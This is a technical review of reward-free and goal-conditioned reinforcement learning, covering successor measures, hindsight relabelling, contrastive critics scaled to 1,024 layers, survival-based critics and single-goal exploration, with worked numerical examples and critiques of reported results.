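# Goal-conditioned and unsupervised reinforcement learning at scale: what agents learn without reward labels, and how that is measured

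## Learning to act without rewards: the problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment (such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation) and adjusting its behaviour according to what happens. It usually receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Unsupervised reinforcement learning leaves this reward out of the main phase of training. The agent still learns by acting, or from recordings of action. Researchers hope it will learn enough about its surroundings to take on tasks specified later.

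The standard formal description of the problem is a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one time step, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, here a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions, and the return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The horizon is the number of steps between a decision and the outcome that matters.

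A reward-free process has states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and a discount, but no reward function. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a process for a simulated human body. Because the process doesn't define what to maximise, the researcher has to replace the reward with another objective.

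### Why drop the reward

Reward functions take work to design. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites a robot experiment that trained a policy to stack one brick on another using a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, each of which had to be carefully weighted. Writing such a function takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and it isn't possible when nobody knows beforehand what good behaviour looks like. *RDA* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to write and revise reward code, still describes hand-crafted rewards as slow to produce, brittle and mostly trial and error. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 people chose between reward functions, some of them with the help of a metric that compares a person's preferences with those a reward implies. The metric lowered their reported workload and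 made them more likely to choose a reward that improved the policy. The study was small, but it suggests that people benefit from help even when choosing a reward, which should be easier than writing one.

Rewards also carry little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by Thinking Machines on fine-tuning language models, roughly estimates that common reinforcement learning methods yield one bit per episode, however long the episode is, while the information from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens (word fragments) in the episode. A reinforcement learning run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore yields about 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on that Thinking Machines trained for a language model of 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz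 and colleagues, 2025) gives the same scarcity of information as a reason why very large reinforcement learning networks looked hard to train.

The scarcity argument needs a qualification, because reinforcement learning works on language models even though rewards carry few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that those few bits are so useful because they bear directly on the desired task, while most of what next-word prediction teaches is irrelevant to any one task. That only helps a model that pretraining has already brought close to success. Simulated robots mostly start from scratch and have to learn everything from rewards, so I expect the scarcity argument to still apply to them.

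The strongest general models in vision and language learned from raw, unlabelled data with simple objectives such as predicting the next token. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning to reach any state in a dataset as the natural counterpart for agents. The analogy is weakest where the agent must gather its own data. Language models train on text written by people who could already write, whereas a humanoid that moves at random mostly falls over. Tirinzoni and colleagues think unsupervised exploration is unlikely to produce useful samples for a body that complex.

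### Four training signals

One way to train an agent without rewards is to give it a goal, often a state that it or another agent has visited, and have it learn to get there. In its purest form, as Park and colleagues state it, the objective is to get from any state to any other in as few steps as possible. Every recorded state can serve as a goal, so a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) without reward labels provides very many training tasks.

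An agent can also train to cover states or to tell them apart. To cover states, it seeks out those it has seldom seen or predicts poorly. To tell them apart, its policy takes a code, z, as an extra input, and training favours behaviour from which a second network can guess the code. The behaviour under one fixed code is called a skill. Neither objective specifies which states matter, so a robot that flails in fifty distinguishable ways may satisfy the second as well as one that walks in fifty directions. These agents usually need fine-tuning, which is further training on a task with a reward.

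A more ambitious approach is for the agent to learn which states will follow from a given way of behaving, and how soon, so that it can work out how good that behaviour is once a reward is specified. Researchers call the result zero-shot if the agent can then handle a new reward or goal without further training of its networks. A behavioural foundation model is a policy pretrained without task rewards that accepts a reward, a goal or a motion as a prompt, much as a language model accepts text.

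Language models can be trained without correct answers by using their agreement with themselves as the signal. The model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the most common answer or the one in which the model has the most confidence. This signal measures consistency, so it can reinforce confident mistakes as readily as correct answers.

"Without rewards" is a slightly loose phrase, because many of these algorithms compute a reward internally, such as 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "reward-free" for methods that learn about a policy's future independently of any reward. It uses "pseudo reward-free" for methods that make up their own rewards for practice. Goal-reaching methods fall in the second group. Neither group has a score for the task that someone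 will eventually care about.

### Predicting where a policy will go

The prediction idea goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For estimating future reward, two states are alike if similar states follow them, so Dayan described each state by its successors and showed on a navigation task how an agent could learn such descriptions. The modern version is the successor measure: the discounted count of the future states a policy will visit from a given state and action. For a finite set of states, the definition that Tirinzoni and colleagues use comes to

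M(x | s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ₊₁ = x), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

where the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The value of that action under any reward r is then a weighted sum, Σₓ M(x | s, a) · r(x).

In a simple example, three states, A, B and C, are in a row. The policy always moves right, C is absorbing (an agent that arrives there stays), and γ is 0.9. From A, the next state is B, with weight 1. Every state after that is C, with weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. The successor measure from A is therefore 1 for B and 9 for C. It can be used to calculate the policy's value for different rewards without retraining. If the reward is 1 at C, the value of moving right from A is 9. If the reward is instead +1 at B and −1 at C, the value is 1 − 9 = −8.

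Conventions differ. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) counts from the current state, which changes the values in the same example to 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 8.1 for C. The paper also notes that when a reward is rare, ordinary value learning learns nothing until the agent finds it, whereas the successor measure improves with every observed step.

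The −8 shows that always moving right is a poor plan under that reward, but the calculation does not identify a better policy. To find one, the agent needs the successor measures of many policies, so that it can pick the policy with the highest value. Storing a separate table for each policy is infeasible, so practical systems compress them. For instance, forward-backward representations factor the measure into two learned vectors.

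### Goals as an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as a second input next to the state. The idea dates from Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), which presented an algorithm for goals that keep changing. The algorithm transferred knowledge from one goal to another and beat standard Q-learning in a moderately large artificial domain. Later systems kept a separate value function for each goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these with one function, V(s, g), that covers all pairs of state and goal. Trained only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it generalised well enough to reach goals in the fourth. The test conditions were favourable, because the function learned from correct values in the first three rooms and had already seen the fourth room's states as starting points. The paper deliberately set aside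 the "thorny issue of where goals come from".

Goal values contain less information than the successor measures they resemble. A successor measure describes a fixed policy, whereas the policy behind V(s, g) changes with the goal, so Blier and colleagues note that one cannot mix goals afterwards. For example, suppose the agent in the row of states can also stand still. From A, the best it can do for goal B is to step there and stay, which has a value of 10, and the best value for goal C is still 9. If the reward is +1 at B and −1 at C, subtracting the goal values gives 10 − 9 = 1. The correct value is 10, because an agent that stays at B never reaches C and so never receives the −1.

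### Hindsight relabelling

Early in training, an agent that practises reaching goals succeeds at almost none of them, so it still gets little signal to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate their remedy, hindsight relabelling, with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed, though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight relabelling stores a second copy of the attempt, in which the goal is a state the agent did reach. This is valid because the goal affected the agent's actions but not how the environment responded to them.

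Suppose the agent in the row was sent to state D but went from A to B to C and never found it. The reward for each step is 0 if the step ends at the goal and −1 otherwise.

| Recorded step | Original goal D | Relabelled: B | Relabelled: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B → C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If an agent aims for state D but moves from A to B and then to C, the record contains only failure under goal D. Relabelling each step with the state it reached turns the same record into examples of how to reach B from A and C from B. In the simplest scheme, the final state of the episode becomes the new goal. *GCHR* (2025), a more recent method built on relabelling, describes drawing a random later state as another option.

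Relabelling can help a lot. In one test, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the agent a string of n bits to turn into a target string, one flip at a time, with no partial credit. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so random flips are very unlikely to reach the target. A standard deep Q-network solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved it up to 50. In their simulated robot tasks, the method did better with plain success-or-failure rewards than with carefully shaped ones.

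A string of bits can match its goal exactly, but in a continuous space a random trajectory never hits a chosen point exactly, so the reward for doing so becomes infinitely rare. Blier and colleagues find it unclear how much of this difficulty relabelling removes. They argue that learning to reach arbitrary states is not a sparse-reward problem, since every state is the goal of some task, and they derive updates that don't depend on an exact hit. In the robot experiments, any state within a fixed distance of the goal counted as a success.

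### Two ways to train a critic, two sources of data

The critic is the network that estimates how good an action is for a goal or reward. Monte Carlo methods train it on what happened later in the recorded trajectory. The contrastive loss that Wang and colleagues use does this by training the critic to distinguish later states in the same trajectory from states in other trajectories. Temporal-difference learning instead trains the critic towards a target built from its own estimate at a later step. For the successor measure, that target is the chance of landing in x right away plus γ times the current estimate from the next state.

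Monte Carlo and temporal-difference estimates differ when no single trajectory covers the whole route. Suppose one trajectory goes from A to B and stops, and another starts at B, moves to C and stays there. A Monte Carlo estimate from A never includes C. Temporal-difference learning first finds that the discounted total for C is 10 starting from B (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), then multiplies by 0.9 to get the correct 9 for A. Joining parts of separate trajectories in this way is called stitching. Its drawback is that the critic's errors enter its own training targets and can accumulate over the many steps of a long horizon.

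Online agents collect their own data while they learn. If the critic overrates an action, the agent will eventually try it and see the actual result. Offline agents learn from a fixed dataset, so they can't test the critic's estimates this way. Wang and colleagues train agents online, Park and colleagues train them offline, and Tirinzoni and colleagues combine online practice in a simulator with a fixed library of recorded human motion.

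### What people still supply

People go on making choices when there is no reward, and some of these do part of a reward's work.

- The goal space, meaning the features that define a goal. Park and colleagues use the full state, so that nobody has to judge which features matter. Andrychowicz and colleagues use only the position of the object on the table. A goal space of x-y positions already tells a walking robot that place matters and posture does not.
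- The goals practised. In the pick-and-place task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, training at first succeeded only when half the episodes began from a recorded state with the box already in the gripper. They later found they could drop this if some goals lay on the table and others in the air. A better choice of goals did the job of a demonstration.
- The success threshold. Somebody decides how close is close enough, and each OGBench task has its own criterion. Somebody also decides what to count. OGBench ends an episode on arrival and reports the success rate, while Wang and colleagues count how many of 1,000 steps the agent spends near the goal. A humanoid that hurls itself through the target and out the other side scores full marks on the first measure and very few on the second.
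- The way the data were collected. Park and colleagues generate their datasets in simulation and tune the difficulty, aiming for at least one task of each type on which the best current method succeeds 20–30% of the time. Whoever makes sure that a dataset covers the useful states has solved much of the exploration problem on the agent's behalf.
- Reference motions. Tirinzoni and colleagues steer their humanoid towards a large collection of motion-capture recordings. These contain no scores and no actions, only the poses of people moving. Still, they show which of the countless ways to move a body are worth having, and a hand-written reward would have had to spell a good deal of that out.

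## Contrastive reinforcement learning with networks up to 1,024 layers deep

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a critic to pick which of several candidate goals the agent went on to reach after a given state and action. It needs no reward labels, because every recorded trajectory shows which states came later. Wang and colleagues ran this algorithm with networks far deeper than the two to five layers usual in reinforcement learning. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, according to d'Oleire Uquillas in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*.

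### How the matching works

The critic consists of two networks called encoders. One turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a goal into a second list, ψ(g). Each list marks a point in a 64-dimensional space. The critic's score is the distance between the two points, with a minus sign:

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

A score near 0 means that the goal is likely to follow. Training works only with the minus sign in the formula. Wang and colleagues print the formula without it, but *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same family of code, includes it.

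One round of training goes as follows.

1. The agent acts in a simulator, aiming at the goals it receives, and stores its trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks a state and action from a trajectory, and takes a later state from the same trajectory as the true goal. It draws the gap at random, favouring short gaps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average gap is about 100 steps.
3. Goals from other trajectories serve as wrong answers. A batch holds 512 state-action pairs with their true goals, so each true goal doubles as a wrong answer for the other pairs.
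4. The encoders adjust to make the true goal easier to pick out.
5. The actor, which is the policy network, adjusts its actions to raise the critic's score.

The loss in step 4 is called InfoNCE. It converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the one for the true goal, g⁺:

loss = −log [ exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

Suppose there are three candidates, with the true goal at distance 1 and the two wrong ones at distance 3. The scores are −1, −3 and −3, and their exponentials are 0.368, 0.050 and 0.050. The true goal gets a probability of 0.368 / 0.468 = 0.79, so the loss is −log 0.79 = 0.24. A critic that gave all three candidates the same probability would have a loss of 1.10. Training lowers the loss by pulling φ(s, a) towards the true goal and pushing it away from the other two. Without the minus sign, the true goal would get a probability of only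 0.06, and training would push it further away.

The comparison can also run in the other direction, with one goal and several state-action pairs to choose from. For that version, Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, give the score that a perfectly trained critic would assign:

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] + a term that depends only on g

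Here p(g | s, a) is the successor measure, rescaled to add up to 1, and p(g) is how often the goal comes up overall. Suppose the goal is a doorway that makes up 2% of the later states after a left turn, 1% after a right turn and 0.5% of all later states. The ratios are 4 and 2, so the left turn scores higher. Since p(g) and the extra term are the same for both turns, the best-scoring action is always the one most likely to lead to the goal.

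The critic's estimates reflect how the agent behaved when it collected the data, and early in training it behaves badly. The agent improves by repeating a cycle in which a slightly better actor collects trajectories that reach goals sooner, and the critic then learns from them. The critic never trains towards its own estimates, so this is a Monte Carlo method.

### The tasks and the deeper network

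This kind of matching exercise needs a lot of data. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (2024) introduced JaxGCRL, a set of goal-reaching tasks whose physics simulation runs on graphics processors. Such simulators collect data up to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones on ordinary processors. JaxGCRL needs 10 minutes on a single graphics processor to train a simulated "ant", a four-legged body with eight motors, to reach goals. In the ant tasks, a goal is only an x-y position for the torso. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes success on open ground as getting the torso within 0.5 units of that position.

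Wang and colleagues used ten JaxGCRL tasks. In some, an ant or a humanoid crosses open ground or a maze, and in others a robot arm moves objects. Training took 100 to 400 million steps, depending on the task.

Simply stacking more layers tends to make a network hard to train. Wang and colleagues therefore built theirs from residual blocks, which add their output to their input:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

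Each block only has to learn a correction to what it receives, and the training signal can bypass it. A block contains four dense layers. Each is followed by layer normalisation, which keeps the layer's outputs on a steady scale, and by a smooth activation function called Swish. Depth means the number of dense layers in the blocks, so a 64-layer network has 16 blocks. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the normalisation or replaced Swish with the more common ReLU.

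### Scores from 4 to 64 layers

Wang and colleagues report these average times at goal, in steps out of 1,000.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
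| Humanoid (open ground) | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The paper's headline gain is 2 to 50 times, but the ratios are a poor guide to how well the agents perform. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* mentions an improvement of more than 1,000 times on the hardest task, the Humanoid Big Maze, where the deep agent still spends 94% of the episode away from the goal. The ratio is smallest in the Ant Hardest Maze, yet the deep agent there scores more than six times as high as the one in the Humanoid Big Maze. The most convincing result is the humanoid on open ground, which went from almost never being at the goal to spending about two thirds of the episode there.

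Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers in the Ant Big Maze and at 64 in the Humanoid U-Maze. The scoring method may partly explain these jumps. An agent earns nothing for getting halfway, so a gait that improves steadily can score close to zero until it carries the agent to the goal.

The deep contrastive agents did better than five other goal-reaching algorithms on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where soft actor-critic, a standard temporal-difference algorithm, learned faster early on and did about as well in the end. Making the temporal-difference algorithms deeper than four layers either did not help or made them worse. Deeper networks take longer to train, though. With a humanoid on open ground, the 64-layer agent needed 6.4 hours of training to beat the score that soft actor-critic reached in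 about half an hour, although it then went on to a higher score. On seven of the ten tasks, the deep agents passed soft actor-critic's final score in less time than soft actor-critic took to reach it.

Wang and colleagues used 1,024 layers only in the humanoid mazes, and only for the critic. They kept the actor at 512 layers because its loss exploded at the start of training with 1,024. In the Humanoid U-Maze, scores kept rising at 256 and 1,024 layers, but a full run took 134 hours at 1,024 layers, compared with about 3 hours at 4 layers.

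### Depth against width

Earlier attempts to enlarge reinforcement learning networks mostly made the layers wider. Wang and colleagues found that widening also helped, but less than adding layers. On all three tasks where they compared the two, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than the widest 4-layer networks, which had up to 2,048 units per layer.

The 8-layer network did better than the wide one with about 1/32 as many weights. A layer that connects w units to w units has w² weights, so L layers have about L × w². The wide network has 4 × 2,048², or about 16.8 million weights, while the 8-layer one has 8 × 256², or about 0.5 million. The number of weights grows linearly with depth and quadratically with width, although Wang and colleagues' text reverses these relationships.

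A possible explanation is that depth lets a network carry out more computations in sequence. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly and so adds computing steps without adding weights. In a puzzle where each switch also flips its neighbours, the recurrent network solved 72% of the training tasks on a 4×5 grid with ten repetitions, while a deep residual network with about five times as many parameters solved 0.3%. On an easier box-moving puzzle, the two networks did equally well. These puzzles depend more on step-by-step calculation than walking does, so the result may not fully apply to the humanoid.

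### From falling over to vaulting walls

Wang and colleagues also compared how agents moved at different network depths. On open ground, a humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. In the U-Maze, where a wall stands between the start and the goal, a 64-layer humanoid struggled and collapsed. At 256 layers, some agents folded forward and launched themselves over the wall, while others sat on top of it and wriggled across.

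Nobody designed or rewarded these movements, so they are good evidence that the agents can discover complex behaviour on their own. They also show that the goal specifies only where the robot should be, so a person who wanted it to walk around the wall would have to specify that some other way. These are selected examples, so they show that the behaviours occur but not how reliably.

Maps of the critic's scores suggest that the deeper network learned to account for walls. In the Ant U4-Maze, the agent must first move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places near the goal in a straight line, even on the wrong side of the wall. The 64-layer critic's scores instead rose along the corridor to the goal, so an actor that follows them reaches the goal rather than walking into the wall.

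### Better data or a better learner

A deeper network could do better because it gathers more useful data or because it learns more from the same data. To separate these two explanations, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once. One, the collector, acted in the simulator and stored its experience. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that stored experience.

When both learners trained on the same data from a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one on all three tasks, so capacity matters. Both did badly with a shallow collector, so capacity can't make up for data that never covers the useful states. A network that learns more also explores further, which gives it better data to learn from.

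Ghugare and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their box-moving puzzles and found that capacity accounted for most of the benefit. A learner with five computing steps did well on data from an agent with only one, even though that agent performed poorly. The results probably differ because of the environments. A poor agent on a small grid still reaches most of the useful box arrangements by chance, while a humanoid that falls over at the start never reaches the far side of the maze.

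If both effects matter, depth should help less when the agent can't gather its own data, and Wang and colleagues found this on OGBench, a benchmark of fixed datasets. Going from 4 to 64 layers made contrastive agents much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third. Keeping the actor shallow while deepening the critic did not help. These results are slightly at odds with the collector experiment, in which a deep network learned well from another agent's data. However, the collector kept supplying fresh data as it improved, whereas a large network could memorise a fixed dataset.

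### Training on short trips only

Wang and colleagues also tested whether deep agents can combine what they have learned. They trained ants in a U-shaped maze only on start-goal pairs at most 3 units apart, then tested them on more distant goals, up to the maze's full 6-unit span. The 4-layer agent reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units from the start. The 16-layer agent had moderate success, and the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the hardest goal.

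This looks like stitching, which is surprising for a Monte Carlo method. Wang and colleagues claim only partial stitching, and even that claim needs some caution. The 3-unit limit applied to the goals the ants were given, not to how far they travelled. An ant that wandered past its goal would have recorded a longer trip, which hindsight relabelling can turn into a training pair whose start and goal are farther apart.

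### Survival reinforcement learning

The deep contrastive agents still did badly in the longest mazes, with a score of 61 in the Ant U5-Maze. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, partly blame the InfoNCE loss, which pushes a state away from every goal in the batch except its own, including almost identical goals from other trajectories. If two ants pass the same corner in different runs, the loss treats the corner in one run as a wrong answer for the other. The representations then spread out evenly, and similar states end up too far apart for their distances to help plan long routes. Researchers call the conflict between spreading representations evenly and keeping similar states close the uniformity-tolerance dilemma.

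Their alternative has the critic predict when the agent will first reach the goal, using a method from medical statistics. For each future step t, the critic estimates the hazard h(t), which is the chance of arriving at that step for an agent that hasn't arrived yet. The probability that the agent is still on its way after step t is the survival probability, S(t) = (1 − h(0)) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t)). The value of an action is then

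Q = −Σₜ γᵗ · S(t)

so every step spent travelling has a cost. If the hazard is always 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the survival probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the value is −0.91. With a hazard of 0.1 the agent takes longer, and the value falls to −4.74. Recordings that stop before the goal also contribute, because they show that the agent did not arrive within that many steps. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study in the same way.

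Comparing the success rate, which requires only one visit to the goal, with time at goal reveals a serious flaw in a critic like this. With 32 layers, the first version of the survival humanoid had a success rate of 100% but a time at goal close to zero, because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over on arrival. The robot arm learned to hit a cube so hard that the cube shot through its target position, giving a success rate of about 90% and almost no time at goal. Only the ant, which is stable on four legs, could overshoot, turn round and stay, and it scored above 800.

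Contrastive critics avoid this problem because the successor measure counts every later visit to the goal, so staying there raises the score. A first-arrival time ignores what happens afterwards. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues fixed this by counting an arrival only if the agent matches the goal for k steps in a row. Setting k to 8 made almost no difference for the humanoid, but with k at 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and often kept its balance. The arm needed a much smaller k because a cube stays put once it stops.

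With this change, 32-layer survival agents clearly outperformed contrastive agents of up to 64 layers on 7 of 12 tasks. The largest gains, of two to eight times, came in long tasks with stable bodies. In most of the ant mazes, the agents spent about 800 of the 1,000 steps at the goal, which is close to the maximum because getting there takes about 200. The researchers then made the Ant Big Maze four times larger and trained both methods on a billion steps of data. The contrastive agent's success rate fell below 30%, while the survival agent's stayed above 80%. The two methods performed about equally in the humanoid mazes. The survival agent did worse on Arm Push Hard because its random exploration rarely brought the arm into contact with the cube.

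These results weaken one of Wang and colleagues' conclusions, that the contrastive algorithm itself is the key to benefiting from depth, because the survival critic also benefits. Both critics learn by classification, the contrastive one predicting which goal followed and the survival one predicting at which step the agent arrived. The results are also the closest thing to an independent replication of the depth effect, since the survival team shares no authors with Wang and colleagues.

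The results are weaker evidence about why contrastive agents fail on long tasks, because the survival agents mostly used a discount factor of 0.999, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0.99. At 0.99, a goal 200 steps away counts 13% as much as one right next to the agent, and a goal 800 steps away counts 0.03% as much. At 0.999, the figures are 82% and 45%. The survival agents may therefore have done better on long routes partly because distant goals counted for more.

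### When the matching is too easy

Yan, Cho and colleagues tried to repair contrastive learning, and their results point to a different weakness from the one the survival team describes. In *Scaling the Horizon of Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to stack blocks, and deepening the networks to 16 or 32 layers didn't help. On long tasks the blocks move slowly, so a true goal often looks almost the same as the current state. The critic could therefore identify the true goal nearly every time by picking the most similar-looking one, without learning what any action does.

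Yan and colleagues made the contrastive task harder by taking some of the negative examples from the same trajectory as the true goal, and they made the actor's behaviour less random. With both changes, performance rose sharply, and 32-layer networks made more progress than shallower ones on some of the hardest tasks. However, training became less stable, and the deep networks did worse on average on some easier tasks.

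This remedy is hard to reconcile with the uniformity-tolerance account. Wrong answers from the same trajectory make the critic separate very similar states, which the survival team blames for poor planning. Both accounts could be right about their own tasks, since an ant in a maze must judge long distances and a block-stacker must notice small changes. But the uniformity-tolerance dilemma can't be a general explanation of why contrastive agents fail on long tasks.

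Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, measured how much the critic learns about actions. On a dataset of a robot arm moving a cube, they compared an ordinary critic with one given only the state. Including the action improved matching accuracy by only about 4.5 percentage points. This is a problem for the actor, which can't change the current state and depends entirely on what the critic has learned about actions.

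Their solution is to give the critic a short sequence of actions, which provides more information about where the agent is heading than a single action does. The actor then also outputs a sequence. With three-action sequences, time at the goal more than doubled on average across 11 JaxGCRL tasks. In the Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network trained this way matched a 16-layer network trained on single actions. On the open-ground humanoid, sequences did as well as or better than single actions at every depth tested. At least in that maze, a more informative matching task therefore gave a shallower network some of the gains that Wang and colleagues got from depth. The sequences can't be much longer, because the actor has difficulty producing them. On the cube dataset, success peaked at five actions and fell almost to zero at thirty, even though the critic was still getting more accurate.

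Park, Son and colleagues leave the matching mostly unchanged and break long routes into stages. They place the representations on the surface of a sphere and calculate waypoints along the arc between the current state and the goal. The actor then heads for the furthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable. The number of waypoints depends on the start and the goal, which worked better in the Ant U5-Maze than any fixed number they tried. Several simpler methods did about as well on short routes, such as the open-ground humanoid task, but the advantage of using waypoints grew with the length of the route.

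## Exploring by aiming at one distant goal

Most of the agents in the previous section practised on many different goals, some of them close by. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave an agent the same hard goal in every trial, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The agent explored, learned to push and lift objects, and eventually reached the goal. They had expected it to fail, because the critic's scores for the goal are little better than guesses until the agent has reached it, and the algorithm has no mechanism to encourage the agent to try new things.

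### The algorithm and the four tasks

The algorithm is contrastive reinforcement learning, except that the policy always receives the same hard goal when the agent collects data. The critic and the actor still train with hindsight relabelling, so if an arm is given the goal of putting a block in a bin but only nudges the block, it learns how to nudge a block. The networks have just two hidden layers, so depth can't explain the result. The critic's score is the inner product of its two vectors, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), which is large when they point in the same direction.

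Three of the tasks use a simulated robot arm, and in the fourth the agent steers a point through a spiral maze. A trial counts as a success if the agent gets close enough to the goal at any step. Liu and colleagues first tested purely random actions, which never succeeded.

| Task | Random trials, all failures | Average trials before the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
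| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

If random actions succeeded once in 200,000 trials, 600,000 trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The arm's first successes are therefore very unlikely to be due to luck.

The most informative baseline is the same algorithm trained on a range of human-chosen goals, from easy to hard. On all four tasks, the single-goal agent had a higher success rate at the hard goal. Liu and colleagues plot these rates as learning curves without giving exact figures, but they report that all five training runs solved the arm tasks. When they replaced the hard goal in the spiral with an easy one near the start, the two methods learned about equally fast.

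The other baselines also aimed at the single goal. Soft actor-critic almost never reached it, whether it received a success-or-failure reward, the same reward with hindsight relabelling, or a dense reward that scored partial progress. A method that proposes halfway subgoals had some success, but only in the spiral. The soft actor-critic result is weak evidence against dense rewards, because Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods had solved these tasks with them. Soft actor-critic's dense reward rose during training, so the agent may have needed more steps or better tuning.

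### What the videos and the measurements show

Liu and colleagues use "skill" in its everyday sense, not for behaviour under a fixed code. They saved the agent at regular intervals and watched what each version did. In all three arm tasks, the agent learned to move its hand first, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. It also did things that brought it no closer to the goal, such as flipping the lid over by punching it. Its solutions differed between training runs. In one run it flicked the block over the wall between the bins, while in another it lifted the block and dropped it gently.

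These observations all come from watching videos. Liu and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurred at each stage, so the order in which the skills appeared is a viewer's judgement. Three measurements support parts of this account.

- They divided the area into small cells and counted how many the object had visited. The count levelled off once the agent succeeded regularly, so exploration did slow down after success.
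- In the lid task, they changed one feature of the state slightly and measured how far φ moved. Early in training, φ responded more to the lid's position on the table, and later more to its height. This fits the idea that pushing came before lifting, but it measures what the encoder distinguishes, not what the arm can do.
- They moved the object by up to 5 centimetres along each axis, either at the start of a trial or partway through. The single-goal agent coped better than the agent with many practice goals in three of four tests.

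Liu and colleagues narrowed down the cause with two further experiments. Training the actor only on the hard goal made it perform worse, so the method doesn't work by specialising the policy in that goal. Replacing the two encoders with one network that takes the state, action and goal together removed the advantage of a single goal. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, also found that their exploration method, which has no goal, depended on separate encoders. Something about the representations seemed to drive exploration, but Liu and colleagues couldn't say what.

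### How an unreached goal can give direction

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They scale every representation to length 1, so the inner product of two representations is a similarity between −1 and 1. They then assume that training aligns each state-action pair with the average representation of the states that follow it, with nearer states counting for more. Taking the inner product of that average with ψ(g) gives

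φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · E[ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)]

The left side is the critic's score, which the actor tries to maximise. The right side is an ordinary discounted return in which the reward for being in a state is its similarity to the goal. Suppose one corridor leads to states with a similarity of 0.8 and another to states with a similarity of 0.1. Because the weights add up to 1, the corridors score about 0.8 and 0.1, so the agent takes the first one whether or not the goal is there.

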